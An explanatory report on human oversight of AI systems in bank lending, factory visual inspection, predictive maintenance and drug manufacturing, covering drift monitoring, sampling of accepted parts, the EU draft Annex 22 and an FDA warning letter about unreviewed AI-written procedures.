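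The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to request information about both. The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, so in a fraud system it would not cover the investigators' blocking rules but would cover the model that scores the remaining payments. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

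Its central idea is *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. They examine the model as a whole and don't decide individual applications. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely even if its underwriters signed off every refusal by the model in seconds, or if it had no underwriters at all.

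The regulators recommend comparing a model's outputs with what later happens, which a lender can't yet do for recent loans. Solozobov describes what banks do in the meantime. Many use the Population Stability Index (PSI), which measures how far the distribution of scores has moved:

PSI = sum over score bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A population stability index above 0.2 commonly counts as a significant change in the mix of applicants. Suppose a lender divides applicants into two risk bands, and the share in the riskier band rises from 20% to 30%. The index is then only 0.05. It reaches about 0.2 if the share doubles to 40%. Solozobov points out that such thresholds come from industry habit and have no known error rates. The index also doesn't change if applicants look the same but repay less often.

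PRODEM, a method that Lebichot and colleagues tested on Mastercard data, uses a second model to estimate how much accuracy a fraud model has lost. Solozobov considers its monthly estimates too coarse for decisions that a bank must make daily or weekly.

Effective challenge would be more useful in a blind period if challengers could slow lending as well as demand a better model. The guidance allows for this. When a bank has to use a model before validating it, regulators suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could apply the same limits to a new group of borrowers until the first repayments arrive.

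### The case for less review

Human review can cost more than running the AI. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that people accounted for 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and AI model usage for 20–25%. Cutting review by a tenth would save about three times as much as making the model a tenth cheaper. MongoDB sells technology to companies that build such agents, and the estimate covers only one kind of work, but it gives banks a good reason to examine what each check achieves.

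Human review also takes time. An applicant who waits two days for an underwriter may lose a flat to someone whose credit was approved sooner, and the lender's records won't show why the applicant withdrew. In fraud detection, waiting for a person to review a clearly stolen card before blocking it gives the thief more time to use it.

The strongest argument is that people decide similar cases differently. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors describe an insurance company that asked several underwriters to price the same risks. Executives expected the prices to differ by about 10%, but the median difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, equivalent to one charging $1,000 and the other $1,760.

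Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams studied an experiment in which a US car lender randomly assigned loan applications to an algorithm or to human underwriters. The algorithm's loans were more profitable and defaulted less often. Both measures cover only approved loans, so they don't show which method wrongly refused more people.

Consistency has a drawback when outcomes arrive late. If one underwriter misunderstands self-employed people's income, others may still approve some self-employed applicants. If a model makes the same mistake, it wrongly refuses all of them, and the lender gets no repayment data that could reveal the error. Differences between strict and lenient underwriters also provide some evidence about refused applicants, as described earlier. A lender that removes its underwriters for being inconsistent loses that evidence, so it has a stronger reason to approve some applicants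 at random.

Pan suggests deciding where to keep human review based on the effect on the customer, the amount at stake, how easily the bank can reverse the decision and how uncertain it is. By these criteria, an agent that assembles documents needs little approval, while a refused loan or a large transfer to a new recipient may need a person. Small approved loans are a reasonable place to start cutting review, since the bank bears most of the cost of a mistake and will eventually see the defaults. Refusals are a worse place to start, because the bank can't tell from its losses or repayment records whether it has cut too much review.

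## Factory inspection, maintenance and drug manufacturing

When a factory uses AI to inspect parts, the hardest errors to see are the defective parts the AI accepts. Workers recheck the parts it rejects, but accepted parts go straight to the next machine or the customer. Lending has the opposite problem, because a lender can't see how the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Fast and slow feedback

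Some inspection mistakes are discovered within hours. If a camera system passes a circuit board with a missing component, the board fails an electrical test further down the line, and an engineer can look up the image the same day. Others may take years to discover or never be discovered. A weak solder joint in a car may not fail until the second winter, when the owner makes a warranty claim. If many cars have the same fault, the manufacturer may have to recall them. A glass particle in an injectable drug may harm a patient without anyone tracing the harm to the vial.

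Faults that reach the next stage or the customer undetected are called *escaped defects*. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) uses a standard measure for them, defects per million opportunities (DPMO):

DPMO = number of defects / (units × opportunities per unit) × 1,000,000

A factory that ships five defective parts in every 10,000, with one possible fault per part, has 500 defects per million opportunities (DPMO). If better inspection caught half of these faults, its DPMO would fall to 250. According to the paper, catching a fault early also saves money. For example, a carpet maker that finds a flaw during weaving hasn't yet spent anything on gluing.

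A factory can count only the escaped defects that somebody reports. Warranty claims stop when the warranty ends, and the owner of a cheap product may throw it away without complaining. A low count of defects per million opportunities (DPMO) can therefore mean that few defects escape or that few customers report them.

### From a camera image to a rejected part

In a typical AI inspection system, a camera photographs each part and a model scores how likely the image is to show a defect. The machine diverts parts that score above a threshold to a worker, who scraps them, repairs them or returns them to the line. The other parts continue without anyone looking at them.

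Circuit-board factories used this layout before they added machine learning. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes software that measures properties such as a component's shift or rotation and compares them with limits engineers have set. Boards outside the limits go to a manual inspection station, where operators find that many are fine.

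Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 0.5% are defective. Its AI system detects 90% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones.

| | AI rejects | AI accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good parts | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Workers re-check 244 parts and find that 199 of them, or 82%, are good. They see many of the AI's false alarms and none of the defects it misses, so they could easily conclude that its only fault is being too strict. But the AI misses five defective parts a day, and the factory ships them. If workers wrongly clear a tenth of the 45 defective parts they re-check, the factory ships four or five more.

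The factory could lower the threshold to catch more defects. Suppose the system then detects 98% of defective parts but rejects 10% of good ones. Only one defective part gets through, but workers have to re-check 1,044 parts. At a minute each, the re-checks take more than 17 hours a day instead of about four. The extra work may be worth it for an airbag component but not for a shelf bracket.

Lowering the threshold helps only with defects that raise the score. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), a study of printing defects on electric shavers, warns that a model trained on few examples may confidently give an unfamiliar defect a familiar label. Even if the system rejects the part, the wrong label can lead engineers to check the wrong machine, because each type of defect points to a different cause.

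### Checking parts the AI accepted

To find the five missed defects, someone has to inspect accepted parts. Only one accepted part in about 1,950 is defective, so a small random sample will rarely include a defective part. The table assumes the inspector recognises every defect in the sample.

| Accepted parts checked a day | Chance that the sample includes at least one of the five |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
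| 500 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 42% |

With 100 checks a day, the inspector finds a missed defect about once every 20 working days. An inspector who recognises only 70% of defects would find one about every 28 working days.

A sample this small can still help detect a large change. Suppose a new supplier's metal is shinier and the AI's detection rate falls from 90% to 60%, so that it misses 20 defects a day instead of five. The number of rejected parts drops only from 244 to 229, which nobody is likely to notice. Managers might welcome the fall in confirmed defects from 45 to 30 as a sign of better production. But over 20 working days, the inspector's sample would contain about four missed defects on average instead of one.

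If the factory investigates whenever it finds four or more defective parts in a month of checks, it has about a 58% chance of noticing the problem in the first month, after shipping 300 extra defective parts. If it checked 400 accepted parts a day instead of 100, and raised the threshold to suit, it would almost certainly notice the problem within the month.

According to *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects*, makers of injectable drugs must inspect every container and remove those with visible defects, and they often then spot-check the accepted ones using a statistical sampling plan. The plan has different limits for critical, major and minor defects. A company that replaces the first inspection with AI can therefore keep the spot check, as long as the people doing it don't see the AI's scores.

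End-of-line tests can find some of the missed defects much faster than random checks because they cover every finished product. A factory might switch on each appliance and measure its power consumption, motor speed and noise. If this test detects three of the five missed defects, engineers get three examples of the AI's mistakes every day, provided they can match each product to its earlier images. The test can't find a scratch, or a crack that won't affect the product until next year.

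In a *teardown*, engineers take a finished product apart to look for hidden faults. This usually destroys the product, so a factory can do only a few. At two a day, the factory would find one of the five missed defects about once every four years. But if a badly adjusted machine weakens a joint inside every part in a batch, a single teardown can reveal the fault, which the camera can't see. Teardowns are therefore a good way to find common faults that the AI can't detect, but they rarely catch its occasional misses.

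The factory can also send parts with known defects past the camera and the workers, much as an insurer can plant seeded errors.

### How accurately people inspect

If people inspected all 10,000 parts without AI, they would probably miss more than five defects. *DualFusionNet*, which presents an AI system for inspecting fabric, cites estimates from textile research that people detect only 60–75% of defects and can concentrate for about 10 to 30 minutes before their performance suffers. At a 70% detection rate, inspectors in the example would miss 15 defective parts a day. These figures are second-hand, cover one industry, and come from a paper whose case for its AI system is stronger if people inspect poorly.

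Human judgement also affects measurements of AI, because engineers commonly treat people's verdicts as the right answers. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) tested an AI system that missed 6 of 96 defective sensors. Most of its apparent false alarms were sensors that human inspectors had labelled good but that had real, faint defects. A worker who re-checks such a sensor may put it back on the line because the defect is hard to see. Some of the 199 "good" parts in the example could be defective for the same reason, and the factory would then record the AI's correct rejections as mistakes.

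People can also do much better than machines. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* describes a small test in which three technicians examined 41 vials of injectable liquid using three methods. People found all the visible particles, both by hand and with a machine's help, while fully automated image analysis found 28%. The automated system was conventional, not AI, and none of these inspection studies documents an AI system that let defective products leave a working factory.

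In this test, 16 of the vials held glass, stopper fragments or textile fibres, so the technicians had far more to find than inspectors on a line where one part in 200 is defective. Their perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do on a long shift with few defects. The automated method's score of 28% is more worrying, because if a pharmacy had used it and asked people to re-check only the vials it rejected, those people wouldn't have seen the vials in which it had missed particles.

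When parts are cheap and quick to inspect, a factory may be able to have people check every part too. At two seconds each, 10,000 parts take about five and a half hours, plus breaks. If inspectors caught 70% of the AI's five misses, the factory would ship one or two defective parts a day. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because a defect too faint for the camera may also be too faint for a person to see.

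### A kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Silverline factory, which makes cooker hoods. A robot arm moves a camera over each hood's glass and metal surfaces, and an AI model marks possible defects on a screen and sounds an alert. The operator examines each marked area and decides whether to accept the hood. Other equipment tests electrical safety, motor speed and noise.

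| | Before | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check one hood | 82 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Operators at the final inspection station | 3 | 1 |
| Share of defects missed | Not reported | Not reported |

Operators also found the work significantly less mentally demanding, and eye tracking showed that they looked at the product 82% less. Ünal and colleagues describe this both as a fall in viewing time and as a fall in the number of looks, which are different measures.

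The defect model was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms. On white hoods, for example, it misclassified the lit icons on the control panel as surface damage. Ünal and colleagues considered this accuracy acceptable for a pilot because the operator verifies every area the model marks. That protects well against false alarms, but not against defects the model fails to mark.

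An accuracy of 85% also doesn't show how many defects the model misses. Suppose it checks 100 hoods, five of them defective, and makes 15 errors. It could have found every defect and raised 15 false alarms, or missed all five and raised ten. In both cases, its accuracy is 85% and most of its errors are false alarms.

Operators now look at the hoods less. This saves them a lot of tiring work if the model finds nearly every defect, but if it doesn't, they are less likely to notice a scratch that it missed. Ünal and colleagues, who work for a company that helped build the system, could find out which is the case by sending hoods with known defects through the station, including some that the model fails to mark.

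In interviews, several operators said they felt less engaged when the robots took over part of the task, and they were cautious about leaving quality decisions to AI. Operators also scored lower on readiness to use new technology with the AI system (2.88) than without it (3.18). This caution might make them more alert to missed defects, but an operator who has replaced three has little time to look for them.

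The model was also sensitive to lighting, because overhead lamps caused reflections and shadows on the metal and glass. The team added lamps, fitted an anti-glare lens and trained the model on images taken under the new conditions. A dimming lamp or a change in the surface finish could cause drift, so the factory needs to keep checking the model after installation.

Showing workers where the AI detects a defect can make their re-checks more effective. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested AI assistance with images of four types of real electronic products and found that explanations improved people's performance. This result is more encouraging than most earlier evidence on explanations, perhaps because workers can compare a marked spot directly with the product.

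### Software that filters the rejections

False alarms take up workers' time and reduce their confidence in the system, so some researchers propose filtering them out with a second model before a person looks. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) warns that filtering too aggressively may also remove real defects.

Pfab and Rothering tested how serious this problem could be, using production data on solder joints that an inspection machine had rejected. Only about 1% of the rejected joints were defective. They wanted a model that would spare people at least 40% of the unnecessary re-checks while letting through no more than 1% of the defects.

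The researchers trained models on the first half of the data and tested them on a random held-out part of that half. Two models met both targets on average. To simulate use in a factory, the researchers then applied these two models to the second half, divided into five consecutive periods.

| | Target | First model, later periods | Second model, later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects let through | At most 1% | 5–9% | 10–15% |
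| Unnecessary re-checks avoided | At least 40% | 42–78% | 40–76% |

Both models missed the defect target from the first period onwards. The kinds of rejected joint changed over time, so a random test on the older data was a misleading guide to how the models would perform on newer data. A factory using them would have made the promised labour savings straight away, but it would also have shipped the extra defects. The test used past data, so no customer received a faulty board because of these models.

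Accuracy would have been useless as a warning sign, because a dummy model that called every rejection a false alarm was 99.2% accurate on the test data even though it let through every real defect.

On average over the five periods, the first model let through about 8% of real defects and avoided about 60% of unnecessary re-checks. At the factory with 244 daily rejections, a filter like this would save workers about two hours a day if each re-check takes a minute. It would also release three or four more defective parts a day, so the factory would ship about 8.6 defective parts a day instead of five.

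Pfab and Rothering note that monitoring the filter requires human verdicts, which the filter is meant to avoid. They suggest random sampling as a simple solution and expect that researchers can find better ones. About one in 34 of the 123 parts that the filter would release each day would be defective, compared with one in 1,950 of the parts the first system accepted, so sampling would take far fewer checks to find a defect. A worker who checked ten of the released parts a day would find a defect about every three or four days.

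### Maintenance alarms

Predictive maintenance systems use measurements such as vibration and temperature to estimate when a machine will fail. If a system raises an alarm about a pump and a mechanic replaces its bearing, nobody learns whether the old bearing would have failed. If mechanics respond to 100 alarms in a year and none of the pumps breaks down, the system may have prevented anywhere from 0 to 100 failures.

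This is selective feedback. It hides a maintenance system's false alarms, because they look like successful repairs, while its misses become obvious when a machine breaks down. In visual inspection, the misses are hidden instead, because the defective parts leave the factory, and workers discover the false alarms when they re-check the parts.

The mechanic can recover some of the missing information by examining the part before throwing it away. If 60 of the 100 old bearings are badly worn and 40 look nearly new, many of the alarms were probably unnecessary. A worn bearing might still have lasted another year, so its condition doesn't prove that the pump was about to fail. For cheap pumps with a backup, the factory could also delay the repair after a random tenth of alarms and see which pumps fail. It shouldn't do this where a failure could injure someone.

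### Which AI models Annex 22 would allow

In drug manufacturing, a regulator may decide in advance which AI systems a company can use and what its staff must check. The European Union's main proposal is *Annex 22*, a new annex to its rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, put the July 2025 draft out for consultation.

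The draft covers critical uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it allows only models that are *static*, meaning they don't keep learning during use, and *deterministic*, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. A camera model that sorts vials could qualify if the company stops training it before use. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses, but companies could use them for less critical work, such as drafting training material, if qualified staff make sure the outputs are suitable.

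A company would also have to show that a model performs at least as well as the process it replaces. Before installing the AI, it would therefore need to measure how many defects its human inspectors find, which companies in other industries often fail to do. Experts, laboratory tests or approved equipment should confirm that the labels in the test data are correct. This would help prevent errors like those in the laser-sensor study, where inspectors had labelled defective sensors as good.

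The draft allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision with the model's help. The company must then describe that person's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. For critical processes, staff may need to review or test every output. The draft also suggests that companies consider having the model mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

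Replacing tests with human review is safe only if reviewers catch the errors those tests would have found, and experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that they will. Monitoring could reveal missed errors if it included cases with known errors. But PIC/S sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and doesn't specify how to measure a reviewer's consistency, so a reviewer who approves everything could count as consistent.

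People who review every output can still miss a pattern across many outputs. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used AI to classify the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When staff compared a few months of results, they noticed that the AI had never rated any deviation at one site as high risk.

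The company had trained the model at a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and rated deviations low or medium risk when those words were missing, although some should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. Bhandari doesn't report any harm to patients, and doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the account.

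Under the draft, companies should divide test data into relevant groups, such as by location, and monitor whether new inputs still resemble those the model was meant for. These two steps might have helped. A reviewer could also have found the pattern sooner with a monthly table of ratings by site.

The industry objects mainly to the exclusion of certain models. ISPE, a professional association for pharmaceutical engineering, wants the annex to allow continuously learning and probabilistic models in critical uses and to set expectations for them, including where people should intervene. In an interview with Cell & Gene (2026), Cuddy of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said respondents to the consultation clearly favoured judging AI by its use and risk instead of only by its technology.

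There is a reasonable argument for using fixed versions of models. When outcomes arrive late, a model that keeps learning is harder to oversee, because by the time a patient reports a problem, the company may no longer be using the version that made the decision. Fixed versions also let the company collect evidence about one model for long enough to learn something. Still, a language model that flags possible mistakes for a person might pose less risk than a deterministic model that releases vials without human review.

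EMA is reconsidering the exclusion. According to its *Good manufacturing practice* page, the agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable in critical uses. It asked experts how much human oversight such systems would still need, and whether no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough for some decisions.

The final text of the annex is taking longer than planned. In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the target. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, so companies can't yet rely on its exact wording.

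### An FDA warning letter about unreviewed AI output

In the United States, the FDA has already applied its existing manufacturing rules to a company's use of AI. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is its warning letter of 2 April to a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records to comply with FDA requirements. The FDA found that the company had broken the rules by failing to check that these documents were accurate and compliant.

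The company also hadn't carried out process validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process reliably produces drugs of the required quality. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent's output had never included it. If the company starts making drugs again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear the output.

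AI was only one of the problems. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. Its quality unit had also failed to make sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* quotes the lawyer James Boiani, who considers the letter a traditional enforcement action in which AI was heavily involved. The letter doesn't report any harm to patients.

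After the company stopped production, some of its drugs were still on sale and within their expiry dates. The FDA asked how the company would verify that these drugs met their specifications and what it would do if complaints or tests revealed a problem. Without proper tests before release, customers' complaints could be the first evidence of a bad batch.

Requiring a signature from the quality unit wouldn't have been enough to prevent the validation failure. An employee could have read every AI-written procedure carefully and found no mistakes, because the problem was that a procedure was missing. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have needed to already know the legal requirements or compare the documents with a list that didn't come from the AI.
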